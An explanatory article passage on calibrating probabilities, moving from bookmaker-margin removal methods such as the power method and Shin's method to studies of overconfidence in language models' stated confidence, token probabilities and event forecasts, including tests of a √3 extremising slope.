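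With two outcomes, the same correction is a straight line in log-odds with a slope of k and no intercept. The margin must be removed first, because applying a slope of 1.10 directly to inverse odds of 0.80 and 0.25 gives 82.1% and 23.0%, which still add up to 105%.

### Prelec's curve

A slope in log-odds is not the only one-parameter shape that could describe the bias. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another in 1998, to describe how people distort probabilities when they make decisions:

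w = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here p is the true probability and w is the weight a person gives it. When α is below 1, w is higher than p for small probabilities and lower for large ones. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted this curve to racing, with an α of about 0.93. To correct a price, an analyst inverts the curve by raising −ln w to the power 1/α, which gives −ln p.

A slope correction leaves 50% unchanged, whereas a correction based on Prelec's curve leaves 1/e, or 36.8%, unchanged. The two can therefore move a price between these points in opposite directions. For example, a slope of 1.10 lowers a price of 45% to 44.5%, while the Prelec correction with α = 0.93 raises it to 45.6%.

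Prelec's curve can give the two outcomes of a yes/no question probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If a forecaster gives 50% to an event, the curve raises both the event and its opposite to 51.0%. With α = 0.65, a much stronger distortion, both rise to 56.6% and the total is 113%. The corrected probability of an event therefore depends on whether the question is about it happening or not happening. A slope correction avoids this problem because log-odds are symmetrical around 50%.

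### Solved and fitted parameters

There are two ways to find k. The bookmaker methods solve for it using only the overround of one set of odds, so *The probabilities implied by bookmaker odds*, a post by the *implied* package's author, calls them "one-shot" methods. The other way is to fit k to past results.

To fit a slope, an analyst needs probabilities for events whose outcomes are known. Suppose 1,000 tennis matches each had odds of 1.25 on the favourite and 4.00 on the longshot, and the longshot won 210 of them. The analyst corrects the proportional probabilities with several slopes and calculates the average log loss for each. The loss is 0.5162 with no correction, 0.5141 with a slope of 1.10, 0.5140 with 1.14 and 0.5153 with 1.25. The fitted slope is 1.14 because it gives the lowest loss.

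Fitting takes a lot of data. Even with 1,000 matches, the 95% confidence interval for that slope runs from about 1.01 to 1.27, so the analyst could hardly tell a moderate bias from a very weak one. Solving needs no match results and gives a separate exponent for every match, but it assumes that the size of the bias can be worked out from the margin, which cannot be checked from the odds alone. The table shows four bookmakers whose odds on the tennis match differ only in the margin.

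| Odds | Overround | Longshot, proportional | Solved exponent | Longshot, power method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.313 and 4.200 | 0 | 23.8% | 1.00 | 23.8% |
| 1.287 and 4.118 | 0.02 | 23.8% | 1.04 | 23.0% |
| 1.250 and 4.000 | 0.05 | 23.8% | 1.10 | 21.8% |
| 1.193 and 3.818 | 0.10 | 23.8% | 1.22 | 19.4% |

All four bookmakers price the longshot the same relative to the favourite, and the match has only one true probability, but the power method gives four different estimates of it. A fitted slope would be the same for all four, since they have the same proportional probabilities and the same results. The power method's exponent has the same weakness as z, because a larger margin raises it whatever the reason for the margin.

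In Whelan's model with disagreeing bettors, more disagreement about the probabilities lets the bookmaker charge a higher margin and also increases the bias. The margin then contains information about the bias, so the approach should work. If the bookmaker's costs per bet rise instead, both odds shorten in the same proportion, as they do down the rows of the table. The margin grows while the relative prices stay the same, so the power method corrects for a larger bias when only the costs have risen.

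When probabilities already add up to 1, there is no overround to solve from. The power method then returns k = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged however biased they are, and the equivalent calculations for c and z also change nothing. This is the case for a language model that gives an event 76.2%, because it implicitly gives 23.8% to the event not happening. The only way to learn the slope from the model's own forecasts is to fit it to resolved questions. An analyst can also use a value from other work, such as the fixed slope of √3, but that value still needs to be tested on results.

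A model asked separately about each of ten candidates in an election might give probabilities that add up to 120%, which looks like an overround. Applying the power method to them would give an exponent above 1, but the excess comes from inconsistent answers, not from a bookmaker's margin. There is no reason to expect that exponent to indicate how overconfident or underconfident the model is.

### Questions with more than two outcomes

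With two outcomes, correcting one probability and subtracting it from 1 gives the same result as correcting both together. With more outcomes, the two methods can move a probability in opposite directions. For example, if one candidate has a 28% chance and nine others have 8% each, an exponent of 1.5 lowers the leader's chance to about 20% when it is corrected against the combined chance of the others, but raises it to about 42% when all ten probabilities are corrected together.

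| Treatment | Leader | Each other candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 28.0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| Ten yes/no questions | 19.5% | 2.5% | 42% |
| Ten yes/no questions, then divided by the total | 46.5% | 5.9% | 100% |
| One field of ten | 42.1% | 6.4% | 100% |

When the question is whether the leader will win, yes or no, the leader is a longshot, since 28% is below 50%. The correction lowers the leader's odds from 0.389 to 0.243, which is a probability of 19.5%. It lowers the other nine candidates to 2.5% each, so the ten probabilities sum to 42%, when they should sum to 100% because one of the candidates must win.

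Treating the candidates as one field means raising each probability to the power 1.5 and dividing by the sum of the results, as in temperature scaling. This compares the candidates with one another rather than with 50%. The leader starts 3.5 times as likely as each rival and ends about 6.5 times as likely, so its probability rises to 42.1%. In this field, candidates above 12.4% gain and those below it lose.

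Dividing the yes/no results by their total also makes them add up to 1, but gives the leader 46.5%, more than the field correction does. The yes/no step raises the odds p/(1 − p), rather than p itself, to the power 1.5, which widens the gap between the leader and the rest.

How an exponent should be applied depends on how it was fitted. Le's slopes for Kalshi come from individual yes/no contracts, so they describe the errors in yes/no prices. Applying them to a whole field as a temperature would be a different correction, as would applying an exponent fitted to complete fields to individual yes/no prices. Neither value can replace the other unless there are only two outcomes.

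### Tests on bookmaker odds

Most comparisons find that proportional normalisation can be improved. Koning and Zijm (2022) review some of them in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*. They report that Štrumbelj (2014), in *On determining probability forecasts from betting odds*, found Shin's probabilities better on average, and that Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017) reached the same conclusion after comparing four methods on tennis, horse racing and greyhound racing.

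Goto and colleagues compared the methods using the odds of five bookmakers on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons. They included their own method, which subtracts the same number of standard errors from every inverse odds. In practice, each outcome's reduction is proportional to √(1 − r), so longshots lose more. For the tennis match, it gives 78.3% and 21.7%, almost the same as the power method. The table shows the average log loss of each method. The last column is a single exponent they fitted to the results for each bookmaker.

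| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Power | Goto and colleagues' method | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 | 1.06 |
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 | 1.08 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 | 1.12 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 | 1.12 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 | 1.15 |

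Every correction beat proportional normalisation at every bookmaker, and the power method's advantage was larger where the fitted exponent was larger. But the gains were tiny. At Interwetten, where the power method helped most, it improved the log loss by 0.0012. That is a little over 1% of the gap between proportional normalisation's log loss and 1.0986, the log loss from giving each of the three results a probability of one third. The differences among the corrections were even smaller. Goto and colleagues' method was significantly better than all the others at three of the five bookmakers, but it never beat the power method by more than 0.00006.

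Small differences in log loss can still affect research that uses the probabilities. Economists use betting odds to measure how uncertain a match is, for example to test whether close contests attract larger crowds. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that the choice of conversion method alone produced contradictory conclusions about outcome uncertainty.

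For the bookmakers that Goto and colleagues studied, the margin was a useful guide to the bias, but using it to set the exponent gave too weak a correction. The study raised the inverse odds to an exponent fitted to match results and then divided by the total, which is equivalent to temperature scaling. Before that division, the totals averaged between 0.95 and 0.98. The power method chooses the exponent that makes the total exactly 1, so its exponents must typically have been smaller than the fitted ones. In a three-way football match, each 0.01 added to the exponent lowers the total by about 0.01, so the difference was roughly 0.02 to 0.05. At William Hill, for example, the margin implies an exponent of about 1.08, while the fitted exponent was 1.12.

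At all five bookmakers, the one-parameter fit also did better than two standard regression models with more parameters. Those models took the raw odds as inputs and had to learn from the data what the odds already contained.

A single exponent worked poorly for draws. Bookmakers usually price a draw as less likely than a win for the stronger team, so the corrections treat it as a longshot and lower its probability. The fitted exponent predicted significantly too few draws at four of the five bookmakers, while proportional normalisation, which doesn't correct for the bias, predicted about the right number at all five. Goto and colleagues suggest that the bias is weaker for draws and propose a second exponent for them. Koning and Zijm cite an earlier study of English football that found a reversed bias in the odds on draws.

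Koning and Zijm tested whether any bias remained after they removed the margin. They used Bet365's odds on home wins in 6,840 matches each from the English Premier League and Spain's La Liga, over 18 seasons. For each league, they fitted a line in log-odds between the converted probabilities and the results. If the conversion is right, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

| League and method | Intercept | Slope |
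|---|---|---|
| Premier League, proportional | 0.068 | 1.021 |
| Premier League, Shin | 0.038 | 0.975 |
| La Liga, proportional | 0.115 | 1.094 |
| La Liga, Shin | 0.074 | 1.028 |

The standard errors are about 0.03 for the intercepts and 0.04 for the slopes. In England, Shin's probabilities showed no significant bias. The evidence against proportional normalisation there was weak, since it failed Koning and Zijm's strict 1% test only after they added each team's recent form and the day of the week to the model. In Spain, proportional normalisation clearly failed, and Shin's method brought the slope close to 1.

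Shin's probabilities for Spain nevertheless failed when Koning and Zijm replaced the straight line with a flexible curve. Home favourites won more often than the probabilities implied, while home longshots won about as often as implied. A steeper slope would have raised the favourites' probabilities but also lowered those of the longshots, which needed no correction. The remaining error was in the shape of the curve, so no value of a single parameter could have removed it. Koning and Zijm suggest that British bettors, whose money these odds had to attract, knew less about Spanish football.

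Other markets have a margin but no bias. In Asian handicap betting, the weaker football team starts with an imaginary lead in goals. Whelan and Hegarty (2025), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, found no favourite-longshot bias in these odds, although the same bookmakers' ordinary odds on the same matches had one. An exponent solved from the handicap margin would therefore correct for a bias that these odds do not have. The same risk arises in Australian football, where Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* compared several methods on 2,375 games and found that proportional normalisation of the final prices was already well calibrated, including for strong favourites and clear longshots.

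Prices can also be biased when the overround is negligible, as it is on a betting exchange, where customers bet against one another. Koning and Zijm describe research by Angelini and colleagues on one such exchange, where prices had a substantial reversed bias both before and during matches. Correcting them required a slope below 1, but the power method would have returned an exponent close to 1 and left them almost unchanged.

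## What overconfidence means in a model's probability

Researchers use "overconfident" for at least three different errors: a model's probabilities may be too extreme, may be too high across the whole range, or may have little connection with what happens. A slope correction can repair only one of these errors. The table shows how often events happened for three invented models, each with one of the errors.

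| Stated probability | Too extreme | Too high throughout | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 4% | 75% |
| 30% | 40% | 13% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 60% | 44% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The bottom row is the same for all three models, so someone who checks only the most confident forecasts can't tell which error a model has. A slope of 0.5 fully corrects the first model's probabilities.

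The second model's probabilities are too high, and an intercept of −1.10 corrects them by dividing the odds by three. A slope correction leaves its 50% forecasts at 50%, although only a quarter of those events happened. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the five rows, the slope with the lowest log loss is about 0.8. That slope improves the 90% forecasts by lowering them to 85%, but it raises the 10% forecasts to 15%, when the right figure is 4%.

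For the third model, events happen 75% of the time whatever probability it gives. With a slope alone, the best value is 0, which turns every forecast into 50%. Adding an intercept of 1.10 turns every forecast into 75%, which is calibrated but doesn't help predict which events will happen. Platt scaling, which uses both a slope and an intercept, can calibrate all three models, but it can't add information that the original probabilities lacked.

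### One hundred conjectures

A test on open mathematical problems produced a large error of the second kind. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unresolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one, then spent about three weeks trying to prove or refute them. The researchers removed eight conjectures that had already been solved and five with faulty statements.

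For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved 9, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs. The last column of the table shows the effect of an intercept of −2.8 on the average probability in each group.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% | 6.3% |
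| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% | 13.8% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 22.3% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 35.4% |

Every stated probability was at least 50%, so no positive slope can bring any of them below 50%. Even the best slope correction, which shrinks the slope almost to zero, would leave forecasts that imply about 44 solutions.

The correction has to come from the intercept. The average stated probability has log-odds of 0.48 and the success rate has log-odds of −2.16, a difference of about −2.6. Fitting the intercept to the five groups, with the slope left at 1, gives −2.8. Fitting the slope as well gives a slope of about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.6. The paper calls the model systematically over-confident, but there is no sign of a slope below 1 in the data, and there are too few data to show that it is above 1.

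The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Always answering 10.3%, the actual success rate, would have scored 0.093, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

The probabilities still seem to have been useful for ranking the problems. Across all pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved problem had the higher stated probability 71.4% of the time, counting ties as half. This proportion is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Adjusting the forecasts with a positive slope or an intercept doesn't change the AUROC, because the forecasts stay in the same order.

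A mathematician who had tried only the 17 problems rated 75% or higher would have found four of the nine solutions. The success rate was 24% in that group and 7% in the rest. But there were only nine successes, and some of the problems were closely related. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value for a random ranking.

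The way the problems were chosen probably exaggerated the overestimation. The model picked the conjectures it rated at 50% or more, and if its ratings contain random errors, such a list will include many that it rated too highly. An intercept of −2.6 might therefore be too strong for problems that someone else picks. The study also has no data on the model's low probabilities.

### Stated confidence in an answer

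Temperature scaling became popular in a setting where it can lower a probability below 50%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) proposed it for image classifiers and similar networks whose probabilities were too extreme. An image classifier spreads its probability over all the possible labels, and a very high temperature makes the labels equally likely. With ten labels, the probability of the chosen one can fall as low as 10%. A language model that states its confidence in an answer gives only one number, and a high temperature can lower that number only to 50%.

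Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved that no temperature can calibrate a model if every stated confidence is above 50% and fewer than half the answers are right. The remaining error is at least the difference between 50% and the share of right answers.

Shen then tested 11 small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on school science and one based on common misconceptions. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature reached this limit. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered 22.4% of the misconception questions correctly. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bins, was 63 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced it to 28 points, almost exactly the predicted minimum, and Platt scaling reduced it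 to 6.

Those 6 points are less impressive than they look, because the model's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.477). Platt scaling must have worked mainly by replacing every stated confidence with a value near the average accuracy. Corrections can also slightly increase the error when it is already small. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, had an error of only 2.3 points on the science questions, and both methods raised it to 3.3.

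The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every combination, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards their confidence, which hardly changed. Such steady confidence could also explain why the models tested by Michael and colleagues were overconfident on most tests but underconfident on easy ones. A model that reports about 88% confidence on every test will be overconfident when it gets 60% right and underconfident when it gets 95% right. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues note that it may be a statistical by-product of a noisy link between confidence and accuracy.

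Much larger models can also have this problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on working out an author's age from written answers. DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88%, with a standard deviation of only 5 points, so its confidence could give little information about any particular answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were significantly more confident when they were wrong. A line fitted to their answers would have a negative slope and would reverse the order of their confidences. Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, but the correlation was only 0.12. This is an unusual task, and these models' confidence may track their accuracy better on other tasks.

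One cause of overconfidence may be that a model produces its confidence figure by a process largely separate from the one that finds the answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced high stated confidence in two small models to a few components in their middle and late layers. These components responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct. When the researchers weakened the components' effect while the model was stating its confidence, the calibration error on a set of factual questions fell from 57 points to 2 in one of the models.

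A very high fitted temperature may mean that the probabilities contain little information. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature of about 47.9, equivalent to a slope of 0.02, to one model's stated confidence on medical questions. This correction squeezed confidences between 50% and 100% into the range 50% to 62%. It kept the answers in the same order, so it did not help decide which ones a doctor should check.

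### Token probabilities

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) examines whether token probabilities agree with numbers in the preceding text. In one example, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to fill in its colour. A calibrated model would give "red" a probability just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

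This looks like the first error because the probability is far too extreme, but no single slope can correct it. Turning 99.7% into the right answer for this bag takes a slope of about 0.002. If the bag held 17 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the right answer would be 85%, and a model that still gave 99.7% would need a slope of 0.30. When a model gives nearly the same extreme probability for both bags, its output no longer reflects the difference between them, and no correction can recover it.

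Some of the 12 models did not favour the more numerous colour. GPT-4o mini often chose whichever colour came first in the text, and its behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the names of the colours. Always giving 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the models did.

The result also held for newer models. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update from the same research group, describes 10,000 new examples for each model. The probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 clustered heavily near 0 and 1. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, while GPT-5.1 sometimes favoured the wrong one. The group switched off reasoning in both models because OpenAI does not provide token probabilities when it is on.

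It is debatable whether this counts as overconfidence. The probability that a model writes "red" is different from its estimate of the chance that the marble is red. A novelist who always writes that the coin landed on heads may still know that coins are fair. Lovering and colleagues argue that the two probabilities should agree. Someone who wants a forecast would do better to ask the model for a probability than to infer one from how likely it is to write a particular word.

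Token probabilities are easier to interpret when the question has a right answer. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked models whether one thing directly causes another and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A higher temperature improved the calibration of Gemma-31B but made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which was already better calibrated. When a model gave the wrong answer the higher probability, changing the temperature didn't reverse the order.

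### What post-training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. The token probabilities of base models are often fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training tends to make their calibration worse.

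In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, using a broad test of factual knowledge with four options per question. The calibration errors in the table are in percentage points and cover the probabilities of all four options. The post-trained models answered in their usual chat format.

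| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

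All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. The chat format accounted for about 3 of the 16 points of change on average.

The researchers also presented each of the four options as the answer and asked the models to state their confidence in it as a percentage. The base models did poorly, with errors between 17 and 52 points, and the post-trained models did worse, at 41 to 71 points. Only one option in four is right, so a model that gave every option 100% confidence would have an error of 75 points. The worst models were close to that, so they were giving high confidence to nearly every option. This is mostly overestimation, which a slope correction could not have fixed.

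The model was also more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. A correction fitted to a model's confidence in its own answers could therefore be too strong when the model is judging someone else's.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. It rewards a response if the final answer is correct and adds no extra penalty for being certain and wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this reward pushes the model to concentrate its probability on a single response. They trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006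 to about 0.001. The lower variance leaves a correction with less difference in confidence to use in telling answers apart.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Mistral and Llama models through successive stages of post-training and found that one count of confident errors grew by up to 13.7 times. Benchmarks may encourage such errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

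The damage can be avoided or reversed. Ma and colleagues rewarded the solution and the stated confidence separately, which reduced Qwen3-8B's average calibration error on mathematics from 44 points to 13 while keeping the gain in accuracy. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further training on example answers restored good calibration in a smaller Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning. A slope fitted to one version of a model may therefore be wrong after an update.

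### Forecasts of events

When a model forecasts an event, it is estimating something outside itself, so there is no particular reason to expect the same errors it makes when judging its own answers. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) collected seven models' pre-match probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup.

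The researchers averaged the seven models' forecasts from the day before each match and compared them with the results. The points on the reliability diagrams broadly followed the diagonal, and the deviations showed no consistent direction. The average forecast probability of a draw was 24.7%, and 27.9% of the matches were draws. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 12.5 percentage points too low to 4.9 too high, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

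This is weak evidence of good calibration, because 104 matches are too few to reveal a moderate error. In the earlier tennis example, 1,000 matches gave a margin of about 0.13 on either side of the fitted slope. With about a tenth as many matches, the margin would be roughly three times as wide, and a slope of 0.8 would be hard to tell from 1.

Averaging can also hide errors in the individual models, since an average is never more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it. The effect was probably small here because the seven models gave very similar probabilities. The models could search the web for half the forecasts, and in those they cited betting markets or odds much more often, so some of their calibration may have come from the bookmakers.

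The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast from 0 to 1. These ratings were informative, although they were not probabilities. The result the model considered most likely occurred 50% of the time in the group of forecasts with the lowest confidence and 73% of the time in the group with the highest. Other forecasting systems seem to hedge towards 50%, which would call for a slope above 1.

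The direction of the error can change between two sets of questions for the same model and the same kind of output. Shen found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on the misconceptions. These temperatures correspond to slopes of 1.03 and 0.11, so the stated confidence needed almost no correction on the science questions but a large one on the misconceptions.

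Most of the evidence on models' stated confidence concerns values above 50%. It shows that a model's 90% is often too high, but whether its 5% is too low needs a separate check. When a model chooses between two answers, overconfidence at the high end implies overconfidence at the low end, because 90% for one answer means 10% for the other. This does not follow when a model estimates the chance that a conjecture will be proved or a law will pass. If the model overestimates such chances throughout, its 5% is also too high, and a correction with a slope of 0.6 would raise it to 15% when it should be lowered.

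## Tests of a single correction on AI forecasts

Slope corrections have had mixed results on models' forecasts of events. A slope of about 1.73 helped one forecasting system and slightly harmed another. One reason to expect a slope above 1 is that forecasting systems often ask a model the same question several times and average the answers. Averages of probabilities tend to lie too close to 50%, whether or not the probabilities come from language models.

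### Why averages need a slope above 1

Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two explanations for this in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* (2014). The first is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the right answer is 95%, and three forecasters say 80.9%, 95% and 98.8%. On the log-odds scale, the first and third miss by the same amount in opposite directions. In percentage points, the low answer is 14 points off and the high one less than 4, so the average is only 91.6%. Averaging the log-odds or taking the median gives 95%.

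The second explanation is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different fact that triples the odds. Both say 75%, so any average of their forecasts is 75%. Together, the two facts multiply the odds by nine, so the right forecast is 90%. A slope of 2 turns 75% into 90%. If both had found the same fact, 75% would be right and the correct slope would be 1.

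The right slope therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Ten runs of one model have the same training and often find the same articles, so combining them adds less information than combining forecasts from ten people with different sources.

The example works because both people started at 50%. Suppose instead that they start from a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each fact triples the odds, so both people say 25%, but the two facts together justify 50%. The average of 25% is too close to the base rate and should go up. A slope of 2 lowers it to 10%, because the slope moves forecasts away from 50%, which is the base rate only if such events happen half the time. An intercept of 2.20 would fix this, but the one-parameter correction has no intercept.

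Forecasters call this kind of correction extremising. A common version averages the log-odds of all the forecasts and multiplies the result by a constant. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a model of this type in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) studied how to combine forecasts from experts whose information partly overlaps. They proposed a factor that depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, as that number grows. They derived it mathematically and not from data on language models, although √3 happens to be close to the slopes that Le fitted to political prices on Kalshi.

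### A slope of √3 on o3's forecasts

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, applied a slope correction of √3 to forecasts from a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents running OpenAI's o3 model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to settle these. The slope correction is the last step.

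The table shows the Brier scores of several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench. The benchmark's yes/no questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from data series such as share prices.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log-odds | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| √3 times the average log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
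| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The uncorrected score was 0.1140. Alur and colleagues call every version in the top row Platt scaling. The fixed version uses a preset slope and no intercept. They describe forms with and without an intercept but do not say which one they fitted.

For the fits on the same benchmark, each question was left out in turn and corrected using a fit to the other 497. No question influenced its own correction, but every correction came from questions of the same kind. Halawi and colleagues released the other benchmark in 2024. The line fitted there lowered the score by 0.0036, about half the 0.0069 from the fit on ForecastBench. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, kept only about a seventh of its gain.

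The constant from theory, √3, did better than the borrowed fit and almost as well as the fit on the same questions. When Alur and colleagues tried a range of slopes on their system, the best (lowest) score came at a higher slope, 2.27. A slope of 2.27 turns a forecast of 70% into 87%, while √3 turns it into 81%. The small difference between the fixed and fitted scores suggests that the exact value hardly mattered as long as it was well above 1.

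The correction may account for only part of the improvement in the table. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 is for the plain average of ten runs, while the corrected score of 0.1076 matches the one Alur and colleagues report for the complete system, which includes a supervisor. The supervisor alone lowered the score to 0.1125. If the corrected score includes the supervisor's effect, the slope contributed 0.0049 of the 0.0064 improvement and the supervisor contributed the rest.

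Even so, the slope correction moved the system from behind the superforecasters on ForecastBench to ahead of them, though the final difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The comparison used the median forecast of about eight of them per question, which scored 0.1110.

A fair comparison has to correct the human forecasts too. The superforecasters' best slope was 1.72, and with it they still scored slightly worse than the AI system did with a slope of √3. Their forecasts were medians, which avoid the distortion from the ends of the scale, yet they needed a slope above 1. The second explanation, that each person has only part of the evidence, still applies to medians. Because combined human forecasts also needed extremising, the AI system's best slope of 2.27 is not by itself evidence of a bias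 peculiar to language models.

### Shading towards caution

Alur and colleagues argue that models hedge their forecasts towards 50%, a bias that probably comes from post-training on human feedback and that changing the prompt did little to prevent. They give two examples from o3's reasoning, both from July 2024.

The first question was whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over the next month. The model noted that the index had risen in about 61% of past months and began with an estimate of 62%. It then listed several risks, including the central bank's tone and thin summer trading, and lowered its estimate to 60%. The index rose.

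The second question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, so the model put the chance of someone breaking it at about 0.13% per week, which implies a chance of about 99.5% that it would survive the month. The model lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against the coming Olympic races and a possible error on Wikipedia. Cielo kept the record.

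These examples show a model shading its estimates, but only slightly. A slope of about 1.2 would undo the first adjustment, and a slope of about 1.1 would undo the second. A slope of √3 would raise the bond forecast to 67%, well above the historical rate the model had used. A single rise in the index is not enough to show that 67% was the better estimate. The swimming example supports a larger correction, since moving from 97% to 99.5% takes a slope of about 1.5.

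Most of the measured gain came from less certain forecasts. Alur and colleagues found the largest improvements for forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. At 70%, a slope of √3 moves the forecast by 11 percentage points. This improves the expected Brier score by about 0.013 if the right probability is 81%, and worsens it by about the same amount if 70% was already right. At 97%, an unnecessary correction worsens the expected score by less than 0.001. A test that uses the Brier score therefore mainly tests the correction in the middle of the range and provides little evidence on whether a model's 3% forecast should be 0.2%.

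### The same slope on GPT-5.1

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which shares an author with *AIA Forecaster*, correcting with the same slope of √3 made the Brier score slightly worse. The test used forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, with market questions and data questions each counting for half the score. As before, the slope was not fitted, so the test questions could not have influenced it.

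*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tests whether its own method beats the slope correction, but not whether the slope correction is worse than making no correction, so the 1.7% worsening could be due to chance. Even so, the slope correction did not repeat the improvement of more than 5% that Alur and colleagues found.

The most important difference between the two studies may be the number of runs. Alur and colleagues corrected a combination of ten runs, while the GPT-5.1 baseline of 0.1517 is the score of a single run. (One passage in the paper describes the corrected forecasts as an average, but the average of ten runs scored 0.1417.) The table compares the two studies.

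| Forecasts | As stated | With a slope of √3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, one run | 0.1182 | not reported |
| o3, ten runs combined | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| GPT-5.1, one run | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |
| GPT-5.1, average of ten runs | 0.1417 | not reported |

Either of the missing figures would help show whether the number of runs explains the difference. There is a good theoretical reason to think it could. A single run contains random error, which makes some forecasts too extreme and lowers the best slope. Averaging several runs removes much of this error but leaves any systematic hedging in place.

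Suppose the right log-odds vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2, and on each run a model states half the right log-odds plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best slope is then roughly 0.75 for a single run and about 1.7 for the average log-odds of ten runs. A slope of √3 would be almost perfect for the average but would make the single run's forecasts worse, even though the model halves the log-odds in both cases.

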